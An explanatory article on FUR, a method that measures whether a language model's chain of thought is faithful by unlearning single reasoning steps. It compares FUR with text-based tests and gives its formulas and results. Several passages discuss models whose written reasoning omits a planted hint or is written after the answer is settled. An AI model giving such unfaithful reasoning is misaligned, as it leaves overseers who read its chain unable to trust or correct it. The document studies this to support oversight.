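# FUR: Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps

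## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps) tests the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers a question. The test trains the model to forget one sentence of that reasoning, then asks the question again. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the model was using the information in that sentence. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, a team of four at the Technion in Israel and the University of Utah, introduced the test in February 2025 in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. The final version, *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. It added a fifth set of questions to the original four and won an Outstanding Paper award.

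Written reasoning is usually called a chain of thought. A user can get one by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to a question. Asked what 5! equals, a model might write that 5! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that the product is 120, and then answer 120. Models tend to do better on problems with several steps when they write such a chain. The chain may not show how the model got to its answer, even though it looks like it does. The same model can also reply without writing any reasoning (its direct answer), and on easy questions the two answers usually agree, so the model must be able to produce the answer without the text.

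### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

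Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a made-up system that explains a model by highlighting words in its input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions with them, while learning nothing about how the model works. So neither people's approval nor their success at a task can measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that if people could judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

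Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a model works out 5! by multiplying only as far as 4, writes down exactly that, and answers 24. Its chain of thought is faithful even though the answer is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the steps are logically correct but have nothing to do with what led to the conclusion, much as a person may give good reasons for a choice made on other grounds.

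Any short text about a large computation leaves things out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examine a common test that plants a hint in the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor favours option B. The test counts the chain of thought as unfaithful if the model switches to B and the chain doesn't mention the hint. By that rule, at least 80% of the chains in their experiments were unfaithful. But when they drew 16 chains per question from one model, at least one chain mentioned the professor nearly 90% of the time. They conclude that many of the chains that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. One mention in 16 tries is a low bar, though, and drawing more chains did little to increase mentions of hints hidden in formatting or metadata. Still, leaving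 out a cause is a different fault from stating a false one. FUR can look only for false causes, because it covers only what the chain puts into words, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

### Four tests that alter the text

FUR responds to tests from the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and checked whether its answers changed. They had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text, so they designed each test to detect one way the text could mislead.

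Early answering cuts the chain off before the first sentence and then after each sentence, and makes the model answer from what is left each time. If the model gives the same answer with half the chain as with all of it, the second half did not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes when the conclusion is already settled. The chain changed the answer on more than 60% of algebra word problems but on fewer than 10% of school science questions.

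Adding mistakes is another test for the same failure. A second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the first model continues from there and gives an answer. An unchanged answer suggests that it does not depend on the written reasoning.

The filler tokens test replaces the entire chain with a row of dots. Longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, regardless of the text's content, and the model might use that computation for work it never writes down. Lanham and colleagues found that the dots did not improve accuracy over having no chain. Other researchers, including Zaman and Srivastava, apply the test to single answers. If an answer stays the same when dots replace the chain, they conclude that the chain did not contribute to it.

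With paraphrasing, the interpretation reverses, and an unchanged answer is the good result. A model that cannot see the question rewords the first part of the chain, and the original model writes the rest. Paraphrasing preserves the meaning, so a changed answer would suggest that the original wording carried information no human reader would notice. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a plain summary from the same group, explains this reversal. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against such hidden information.

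Tutek and colleagues compare FUR mainly with Add-mistake, a method that inserts an error into the model's written reasoning. One of their questions is whether Eminem would perform well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote that he is a skilled rapper but not necessarily good at math, that his lyrics are mostly storytelling, wordplay and social commentary, and that clever rhymes about geometry are not the same as solving complex problems. GPT-4o mini then rewrote the opening sentence to say that Eminem is "a talented mathematician" who may not be any good at rapping. Lanham and colleagues would have had the model continue its reasoning from the false sentence, but Tutek and colleagues insert it into the original chain and leave the later steps unchanged. Under Add-mistake, the chain counts as faithful only if the model's answer changes.

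### Why Tutek and colleagues change the parameters

Suppose LLaMA answers no both before and after the swap. The model learned in training that Eminem is a rapper, and that knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Rewriting or deleting a sentence in the prompt doesn't change those numbers. This undisputed point is the first premise of Tutek and colleagues' case against text-based tests.

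FUR's next premise is that a model can use its parameters to rebuild what the tester removed. It cites research in which models retrieve intermediate facts internally without writing them down. LLaMA may therefore still be answering no because Eminem is a rapper, which is what the original sentence said, so an unchanged answer does not show that the step's content had no effect.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. Models are very sensitive to their prompts, and false statements in a prompt can make them drop answers they otherwise give consistently. If LLaMA switches to yes, it may only have gone along with the new sentence about a talented mathematician, which would not explain why it said no before. Tutek and colleagues argue that a tester who changes only the text cannot tell when a model has rebuilt the reasoning or been misled, though they do not claim that either happens every time.

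Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency, the agreement of a model's outputs with one another. None of the tests examines the weights, so a model could pass them even if it produced its answers and its explanations by separate internal routes. To support this argument, they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. For one model on one logic task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 2% to more than 60%, depending on the test.

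Tutek and colleagues adopt this argument and use it to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness is how much the answer depends on the reasoning text in the prompt, which researchers measure by altering that text. Parametric faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning matches what the model's parameters use to reach the answer. They conclude that testing a claim about the parameters requires changing the parameters.

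The last step does not fully follow, because the premises show only that altering the text is not enough, which leaves open other ways of intervening inside a model. Tutek and colleagues mention one, a 2024 study by Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria that alters a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the parameters alone. Parcalabescu and Frank are also more cautious, writing that even with access to a model's internals, it is unclear how much the parameters behind the answer and those behind the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

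### The case for testing the text anyway

A good defense of the text-based tests is that people who want to supervise a model by reading its chain of thought need the answer to depend on what they read. If the model can get from the question to the answer without using the text, a reader can approve every sentence and still miss the reason for the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore defines reasoning as faithful when the information that matters flows from the prompt into the chain of thought and from there into the answer, and as unfaithful when it bypasses the chain. By that definition, tests should measure contextual faithfulness, which FUR does not do because it looks at direct answers given with no chain in the prompt.

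The reply seems right, but it only gives a reason to care about contextual faithfulness. It does not make a text-based test evidence about the parameters. A model can also depend on the text in more than one way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its chain of thought from whether the rest of its output follows a wrong chain.

In practice the two kinds of faithfulness overlap. Sun and colleagues trained three small models to write chains of thought that score well on one kind, then measured the other. Training on a FUR-style score raised text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on text-based scores raised the FUR-style score in 40 of 48. The size of the gain depended heavily on which text-based test they trained on. These figures use FUR's own idea of parametric faithfulness, so any fault in that idea affects them too.

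### Two cases that pull the measures apart

LLaMA might answer no to the Eminem question directly because its parameters associate him with rap and not with competition mathematics. If it gave that reason when asked to reason, the chain would accurately describe why it answered no, but the answer would stay the same if the chain were cut short or replaced with dots. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such an answer pre-committed, because it is determined before the chain begins. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. Tutek and colleagues build on this, arguing that early answering and filler tokens test whether a chain was necessary, and that an unnecessary chain can still be faithful. This is also a problem for Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If self-consistency includes passing the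 early answering test, the Eminem chain would fail it despite being faithful.

Something close to this happens in real models. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted hints in prompts and tracked a model's confidence in its final answer after each step of the chain. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had high confidence in the hinted answer before the chain began, and that confidence stayed roughly flat. The model also stated in the chain that the hint was the reason for its answer.

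Now suppose a model does follow its text. It writes that Eminem's lyrics are not about mathematics and answers no because of that sentence. Its direct answer, given without a chain, would also have been no, but for a different reason, for example that he left school early. Altering the text can change the answer, so the chain scores well on contextual faithfulness. Erasing the fact about his lyrics from the parameters doesn't change the direct answer, so the chain scores badly on parametric faithfulness. The chain is a fair account of the answer the model gave after writing it but a poor account of the direct answer, so the right verdict depends on which answer the chain is supposed to explain. FUR keeps only questions on which the two answers agree, and assumes that the same reasoning produced both.

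Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found reasoning text that influences the answer without informing the reader. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on a stronger model's output, chains that never acknowledged the hint still shifted the model's confidence toward the hinted answer as they progressed. These chains omit a cause of the answer, so they don't quite match the imagined case, but they do show that a chain's influence on the answer is poor evidence that it gives an honest account.

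### The two-stage framework

Before introducing FUR, Tutek and colleagues describe a general method for testing parametric faithfulness. In the first stage, the model writes a chain of thought, and the tester edits a copy of the model, targeting the parameters that store the information in one step of that chain. The tester then checks the edit and continues only if it passes, because a model with general damage will also give different answers, and those would not be evidence about the step.

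The second stage compares the modified copy with the original. The tester can have the two models answer directly and count how often their answers differ, have them reason first and compare the reasoning as well as the answers, or do both. The more faithful the original chain was, the larger the differences should be.

The recipe does not specify how to change the parameters, and Tutek and colleagues intend it for other kinds of written explanation too. FUR, one instance of the recipe, unlearns a single sentence of the chain, checks that the model still answers other questions the same way, and compares its direct answers before and after unlearning.

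## How FUR erases one step and scores the effect

FUR first gets two answers from the model to the same multiple-choice question. For the direct answer, the prompt contains the question and its options and ends with "The single, most likely answer is (", so the model writes a letter next. Tutek and colleagues take the probability the model gives to each option's letter and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. The most probable letter is the direct answer. For the second answer, the model first writes a chain of thought, then receives another prompt that contains the question and the chain and asks for a letter. The model always writes its most probable next word, so each question has exactly one chain.

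Tutek and colleagues score only the questions on which the two answers agree. The rest of the procedure goes as follows:

1. Split the chain into sentences. Each sentence is one step.
2. Drop any sentence with fewer than two content words (nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and numbers). These are usually stray list numbers such as "1." that the software mistook for sentences.
3. Take a fresh copy of the model and train it for five passes to unlearn one step.
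4. Ask the copy for a direct answer and compare it with the original direct answer.
5. Repeat the training and the comparison with a new copy for every remaining step.

A chain with six usable steps therefore yields six modified models, each with one step erased. The final prompt omits the chain because the model could otherwise read the erased information there instead of relying on its parameters.

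Tutek and colleagues ran FUR on four open models, LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. They drew about 250 questions from each of five datasets. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA have school science questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, like the one about Eminem. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and Sports asks whether a statement about sport is plausible. The average chain had between 3.7 and 10.2 steps, depending on the model and dataset.

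### The words to forget and the words to keep

Suppose one step of a chain is "Refract means to bend light." FUR turns the sentence into a forget set, a list of words whose probability the training will push down. Each content word is a target, and the text before it is the input:

| Text before the word | Word to forget |
|---|---|
| the question, the options and any earlier steps | Refract |
| the same, then "Refract" | means |
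| the same, then "Refract means to" | bend |
| the same, then "Refract means to bend" | light |

FUR targets only content words, so it skips "to". In early trials, Tutek and colleagues targeted every word, and the models often lost the ability to write fluent reasoning, when the aim was to remove only the knowledge in the step. Restricting the targets to content words is still a rough filter, because "means" is a verb and FUR therefore makes it less likely along with "bend" and "light", although it has nothing to do with refraction. The training also acts only on the probability of particular words in a particular place, so the method relies on the assumption that the fact about refraction disappears with them.

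FUR uses a retain set to limit changes to the model's other behavior. For each step to be erased, Tutek and colleagues pick four random steps from chains that the model wrote for other questions in the same dataset. They penalize the copy if its predictions at the content words in these four steps move away from the original model's.

Each layer of these models contains an attention component, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately using two matrices. FUR updates only the second of these matrices. Earlier research found that the feed-forward component works like a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second supplies the associated information. Methods for editing single facts often change the same matrix. Tutek and colleagues tried two of those methods, ROME and MEMIT, but both need facts in a fixed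 format, which chain-of-thought sentences don't have, and both work poorly when someone rephrases the fact.

### Why the training doesn't simply run backwards

Ordinary training raises the probability of the words in the training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse, lowering a word's probability to make the model forget it. It minimizes the average of log π_θ(y | x) over the forget set, where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the copy gives to word y after text x. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the probability even when the word is already very unlikely, which can ruin the whole model.

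FUR uses negative preference optimization (NPO) instead. NPO compares the copy with the frozen original model, whose probability for the same word is π_ref(y | x). If r is the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), the NPO loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)]

where E is the average over the forget set and β is a positive constant that Tutek and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start the copy and the original are identical, so r is 1. As the copy forgets the word, r falls toward 0 and so does the loss. Unlike gradient ascent, NPO therefore has a floor.

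The size of each push comes from the gradient of this loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of log(1 + r^β) is β r^β / (1 + r^β) times the gradient of log r. The original model is frozen, so the gradient of log r is the same as the gradient of log π_θ(y | x), which is exactly what gradient ascent uses. Multiplying by 2/β cancels the β and leaves

gradient of NPO = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] × gradient of gradient ascent

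for each word. The factor in square brackets is 1 when r is 1 and shrinks to 0 as r does, so NPO pushes less and less on words that the copy has already forgotten.

With β at 0.1, the factor shrinks slowly. It is about 0.94 for a word that has lost 72% of its probability, about 0.77 for a word at a hundredth of its original probability, and 0.18 for a word at one ten-billionth. So over much of the range in which FUR operates, NPO behaves a lot like gradient ascent, and the restraint probably comes more from the small number of passes, the learning rate and the penalty on the retain set.

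That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

K = E[Σ π_θ(w | x) log(π_θ(w | x) / π_ref(w | x))]

The sum is over every possible next word w, and the average is over the retain set. K is 0 when the copy predicts exactly what the original does and grows as their predictions diverge. FUR minimizes L_NPO + K. Tutek and colleagues also tried another way of protecting the retain set, but it always gave slightly worse results.

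Each of the five passes updates the parameters once. On the first pass, the copy still equals the original, so the NPO factor is 1 and the KL penalty has no gradient. The first update is therefore plain gradient ascent, and both safeguards take effect from the second.

### Checking that the step is gone and the rest is intact

Efficacy measures how much less likely the copy is to write the step. Tutek and colleagues put the question and the earlier steps in the prompt, exactly as the original model wrote them, and compute the probability of the target step under each model. If p is the original model's probability and p* is the copy's,

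efficacy = (p − p*) / p

An efficacy of 43% means the step has lost 43% of its probability. Tutek and colleagues want the model to be less likely to write the step but still able to. They do not aim for 100% because a model that could never write the step would probably have lost some of its fluency.

FUR describes p as a length-normalized probability, which should make long and short steps comparable, but the printed formula doesn't achieve this. It multiplies the probabilities of the step's T tokens (words or pieces of words) and divides the product by T. Because T is the same before and after unlearning, it cancels out of the efficacy formula, leaving the fall in the probability of the whole step. Small drops in the token probabilities compound across the step. If a 12-token step has an efficacy of 43%, the average token has lost less than 5% of its probability.

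The more common way to normalize for length is to take the T-th root of the product. If the reported figures were calculated that way, an efficacy of 43% would mean that the average token lost 43% of its probability and the 12-token sentence as a whole lost 99.9%. The formula as printed implies much less forgetting.

Specificity measures whether the copy still answers other questions in the same way. Tutek and colleagues choose 20 other questions from the dataset once and use the same 20 for every modified model:

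specificity = (number of the 20 answers that stay the same) / 20

Each changed answer lowers the score by five percentage points. Even a precise edit can lower the score, because some of the 20 questions may need the fact that FUR erased. Tutek and colleagues noticed this in Sports, where many questions share knowledge. The score also leaves out some damage. A copy can become much less confident in an answer without changing it, and damage confined to the question under test doesn't lower the score because that question is not among the 20.

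The third check is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, from high school to professional level. Running it after every unlearned step would have taken too much compute, so Tutek and colleagues picked 10 chains at random for each model and dataset. They ran the full exam on the model copy produced by unlearning each of the roughly 50 steps in those chains.

All three measures depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. A higher rate erases more of the step but does more damage elsewhere. Tutek and colleagues tried several rates on 30 questions for every model and dataset. They chose the rate with the highest efficacy among those whose average specificity rounded to at least 95%, or about one changed answer in 20. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-3-8B had an efficacy of 35% and a specificity of 98% at a rate of 0.00001. Tripling the rate raised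 efficacy to 66% but lowered specificity to 91%, so they kept the lower rate. Phi-3-mini needed a rate ten times as high on the same dataset. The choice of rate did not depend on how often the tested answers changed. If it had, they could have picked the rate that made the chains look most faithful.

With the chosen rates, the main runs gave these averages, with efficacy first and specificity second, both in percent:

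| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 43.2 / 98.3 | 44.1 / 97.7 | 20.8 / 98.1 | 48.3 / 95.7 | 39.6 / 97.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 30.7 / 98.1 | 36.6 / 96.1 | 29.3 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 96.9 | 28.9 / 95.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.5 / 96.4 | 72.1 / 97.6 | 50.6 / 94.8 | 65.4 / 96.3 | 48.6 / 95.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 40.8 / 99.5 | 44.2 / 99.4 | 31.1 / 97.0 | 18.7 / 98.2 | 11.0 / 97.4 |

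Efficacy ranged from 11.0% to 72.1% and specificity from 94.8% to 99.5%. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points, from 69.9% to 69.6% for Phi-3-mini. These results are good evidence that unlearning one sentence leaves the models generally intact, but weaker evidence that it erases the sentence. The evidence of erasure is especially weak for Phi-3-mini on TruthfulQA, where the average step kept 89% of its probability. If the answer doesn't change in that case, it may be only because FUR erased very little.

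### From changed answers to a score

FF-HARD is a yes-or-no score for a whole chain. Let y be the original direct answer and y*(i) the direct answer after unlearning step i. Then

FF-HARD = 1 if y*(i) ≠ y for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

The FF-HARD score for a dataset is the percentage of chains that score 1. A chain scores 1 if unlearning any single step changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues argue that one faithful step shows that the chain captures the gist of the model's reasoning. However, this rule gives longer chains more chances to pass. Sun and colleagues built their own version of FUR and added a score that avoids this problem by measuring the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer.

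FF-SOFT is a score for one step. It is the probability that the original answer loses when FUR unlearns that step:

FF-SOFT(i) = p(y | original model) − p(y | copy without step i)

Suppose LLaMA gives "no" a probability of 0.90 when asked directly about Eminem and the Mathematical Olympiad. After the model unlearns the sentence that describes him as a rapper, that probability falls to 0.35. The step's FF-SOFT is 0.55, and since "yes" is now more likely, the chain scores 1 on FF-HARD. If unlearning a later sentence about clever rhymes lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.85, that sentence's FF-SOFT is 0.05. Tutek and colleagues designed FF-SOFT to show which sentences matter more to the answer, in this case the one that describes him as a rapper.

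FUR defines FF-SOFT as a number between 0 and 1, but it can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, the model became more confident in its original answer after unlearning a sentence of background information.

According to FUR, a changed answer supports a confident claim that the step was faithful, as long as the model's general abilities survived. The paper interprets an unchanged answer much more cautiously. The chain may have been unfaithful, the method may have failed to find and erase the reasoning the model used, or the model may have had several valid routes to the answer. Suppose a model knows both that Eminem is a rapper and that he left school early. Erasing the first fact might leave the answer unchanged because of the second, even if the model did use the first, as the chain stated.

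Only the last explanation would mean the chain is unfaithful, and FUR cannot distinguish it from the others. Tutek and colleagues therefore call the FF-HARD percentage a lower bound on how often a model's chains are faithful, assuming the changed answers came from valid interventions.

### What it costs and where it works

Unlearning every step for one model and one dataset took an average of 2 hours and 27 minutes, or about 35 seconds per question. The evaluations that Tutek and colleagues ran after each pass raised the average to 17 hours and 40 minutes. The smaller models needed one GPU with 49 GB of memory, and the larger ones needed two.

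Sun and colleagues report a much longer time for FUR, about 20 minutes per question on an A100, a data-center chip. Their models were similar in size, so the difference probably comes from the implementation. On the same chip, early answering took 0.04 seconds per question and adding mistakes took about 4 seconds. Even at the shorter time, FUR is far slower than the tests that alter the text, because it has to train a new copy of the model for every sentence.

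Training the second feed-forward matrices also takes a lot of memory, because they hold a large share of a model's parameters. Tutek and colleagues tested a variant that uses less memory through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original matrix fixed and trains a correction to it, formed by multiplying two much thinner matrices. For a 4,000 by 14,000 matrix, full training adjusts 56 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction has 8 × (4,000 + 14,000) = 144,000.

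Tutek and colleagues also tried LoRA, with ranks of 8, 32 and 128, on the two LLaMA models, using 30 questions each from Sports and StrategyQA. The best learning rates were about 100 times those for full training. FF-HARD scores matched those from full training and sometimes exceeded them. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, every variant changed the answers to the same questions. Tutek and colleagues suggest that the relevant knowledge may occupy only a small part of each matrix, but it is also possible that those questions were the easiest to change. With so few questions, the trial shows only that LoRA is workable, and Tutek and colleagues still think completely removing information requires full training.

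FUR needs access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot apply it to models that companies offer only through an online interface. It is also harder to apply to reasoning models, which write chains thousands of tokens long before answering, because each chain has so many steps to unlearn. The steps can be unlearned independently, so a tester with enough hardware could process them in parallel. Tutek and colleagues also propose training a second model to predict which steps matter most and unlearning those first.

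They tested only English multiple-choice questions, although neither score strictly requires answer options. They also avoided arithmetic because they expected facts to be easier to unlearn than procedures. Sun and colleagues explain why unlearning is hard for both mathematics and code. The words "bend" and "light" carry much of the content of a sentence about refraction, but the content words in a calculation of 5! are mostly numbers, which the model also uses in many other calculations. Lowering the probability of "120" doesn't reliably remove the knowledge of how to multiply 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, and it may disrupt unrelated calculations that contain 120.

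## How often answers changed, and how text-based tests compare

Unlearning a single sentence changed the direct answer for about half of the chains Tutek and colleagues tested. The percentage of such chains, called FF-HARD, ranged from 22.2% for Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA to 85.7% for LLaMA-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA. All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so larger models may behave differently.

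Each percentage below comes from fewer than 230 questions, because Tutek and colleagues set aside 20 of the roughly 250 in each dataset and dropped those on which the direct answer and the chain-of-thought answer disagreed. They ran Add-mistake on the same questions, with a mistaken version of every step, so both tests had one chance per step to change the answer. The table gives FF-HARD first and the Add-mistake rate second, both in percent:

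| Dataset | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenbookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

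FUR changed more answers than Add-mistake in 15 of the 20 cases, and the averages across all 20 are about 50% for FUR and 35% for Add-mistake. Most of that gap comes from ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA, where FUR averages 52% and Add-mistake 30%. On the two yes-or-no datasets, Sports and StrategyQA, FUR averages 46% and Add-mistake 43%. The gap may be smaller there because, with only two options, a false sentence that counts against one answer also supports the other.

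### Where Add-mistake changed more answers

In four of the five exceptions, the gap is less than three percentage points. With 230 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so those four cases are effectively ties.

Two of the ties are in Sports, where many questions share knowledge and even a precise edit can lower specificity, so Tutek and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate. For LLaMA-3-8B, doubling the rate would have raised FF-HARD on the 30 trial questions from 27% to 43%, but with specificity at 94%, just under the limit.

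The large exception is Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA, where FUR changed 22.2% of answers and Add-mistake changed 49.7%. The most likely explanation is that FUR erased too little. The average step lost only 18.7% of its probability, and the three cases with the lowest efficacy also have the three lowest FF-HARD scores. In the trials, doubling Phi-3-mini's learning rate raised efficacy on StrategyQA from 14% to 40% and changed 16 of 30 answers instead of 5. But specificity fell from 98% to 93%, so Tutek and colleagues kept the lower rate. The 22.2% is therefore poor evidence that Phi-3-mini's reasoning on StrategyQA is less faithful than the other models'.

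### Longer chains have more chances to pass

Most steps did not change the answer. Tutek and colleagues report the percentage of individual steps that did, for every dataset except TruthfulQA:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 19.8 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.8 | 29.8 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.3 | 32.1 | 21.2 | 22.1 |
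| Phi-3-mini | 16.2 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 8.2 |

A chain passes FF-HARD if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so longer chains have more chances to pass. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning a step changed the answer about equally often for LLaMA-3.2-3B (23.8%) and Mistral-7B (23.3%), but their FF-HARD scores are 64.4% and 40.0%. LLaMA-3.2-3B's chains averaged 7.3 steps and Mistral-7B's averaged 3.7. This difference in length probably explains much of LLaMA-3.2-3B's lead in the main table.

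When one step changes the answer to a question, other steps in the chain tend to change it too. If every step on ARC-Challenge had an independent 23% or 24% chance of changing the answer, about 86% of LLaMA-3.2-3B's chains and 62% of Mistral-7B's would contain at least one step that did. The actual shares were far lower. The chain may repeat the same important fact in several sentences, or the model may be less confident in some answers than in others.

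### Why a higher rate does not make a better test

Tutek and colleagues suggest that text-based tests may underestimate faithfulness, because FUR classifies more chains as faithful. That would follow if the extra chains were faithful, but there is no independent record of how the models reached their answers to check this against. They acknowledge this, and describe the comparison as a way to see whether FUR shows different trends from an existing test.

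FF-HARD can rise without the reasoning becoming more faithful. In the trials with LLaMA-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, raising the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005 increased FF-HARD from 83% to 100% on the same chains of thought, while specificity fell from 95% to 85%.

Across all the trials, efficacy and FF-HARD had a correlation of 0.889. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, since stronger unlearning changes more answers. However, a higher learning rate also does more general damage, which could produce the same pattern. In the 20 main results, where the learning rate is fixed for each model and dataset, the correlation is only about 0.07, so something other than efficacy must explain most of the differences between models.

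A model's uncertainty may partly explain how often its answers changed, since an answer close to a guess should be easy to change by any method. Without written reasoning, LLaMA-3.2-3B got 50% of the Sports questions right, about what guessing would achieve, and each test changed about 65% of its answers. LLaMA-3-8B got 82% right, and each test changed about 30% of its answers. The smaller model also wrote longer chains, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

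The Add-mistake rates may also be too low, because Tutek and colleagues leave the steps after the mistake unchanged. In Lanham and colleagues' original test, the model continues from the mistake, so the error can spread. In one of their examples, 30% of a population owns at least one television, 24% of those people own at least four, and the question asks what share of the population owns at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After a second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

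With the later sentences unchanged, the chain would still give 7.2% and name the correct option, and the model could copy its answer from there. This probably makes Tutek and colleagues' version of Add-mistake weaker than the original. In some cases it could be stronger, because a model that continues from the mistake, as in the original, might correct it. Without a run of both versions on the same chains, it is unclear how much of FUR's 15-point lead comes from this choice.

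Lanham and colleagues also drew a weaker conclusion from a changed answer than Tutek and colleagues do. They say a changed answer shows that the model is probably not ignoring its reasoning, which rules out one kind of unfaithfulness. Tutek and colleagues treat the same result as showing that the chain is faithful.

### Whether people pick out the same steps

Tutek and colleagues also compared FF-SOFT, the probability that the original answer loses when FUR unlearns a step, with human judgment. They used 100 steps that the two LLaMA models wrote for ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA questions, such as whether George Washington's speeches could have been recorded live to a compact disc. Fifteen volunteers, all master's or PhD students familiar with language processing, rated from 1 to 5 how well a step supported the model's answer. They saw the question, the answer and the whole chain with that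 step highlighted. Each step received one rating.

The correlation between FF-SOFT and the ratings was 0.15. With 100 steps, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.34, which is consistent with no relationship but makes a strong one unlikely.

The choice of steps makes the correlation harder to interpret. Sixty steps had an FF-SOFT above 0.50, 20 were between 0.25 and 0.50, and for the other 20, unlearning had made the model more confident in its answer by at least 0.25. Tutek and colleagues left out steps with smaller effects, and comparing extremes usually makes a correlation look stronger than it would be across all steps. Only one person rated each step, which usually makes a correlation look weaker because a single rating is noisy. It also makes it impossible to check how well the annotators agreed.

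The weak correlation between human ratings of support and FF-SOFT suggests that the ratings are a poor guide to FF-SOFT, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's older argument that people's approval cannot measure faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues go further and conclude that the steps FUR identifies as important do not seem plausible to people. The correlation doesn't show that, because the annotators may have rated nearly every step as supportive, including the important ones. A step's support for the answer is also only one part of plausibility. For example, a sentence giving the years of Washington's life is believable, but it supports the answer only together with the date of the first compact discs.

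### Paraphrasing and CC-SHAP

Tutek and colleagues tried two other existing tests. Paraphrasing, which counts a chain as unfaithful if rewording it changes the answer, flagged an average of 2.84% of chains across four datasets. The rate was highest for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge (9.73%) and lowest for Phi-3-mini on Sports (zero). They stress that the remaining 97% are not necessarily faithful, because an unchanged answer shows only that the answer didn't depend on the exact wording.

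Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the model's answer and to its explanation, then checks whether the two sets match. It gave no score in 90.24% of cases, because the estimated contributions to the answer were often exactly zero, which left nothing to compare. Tutek and colleagues suspect the contributions were zero because the evidence for the answer is stored in the model rather than in the question. However, Sun and colleagues obtained average CC-SHAP scores of 0.64 to 0.92 for three other models on OpenbookQA, so the models or the setup may have caused the missing scores.

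### Chains that leave out a planted hint

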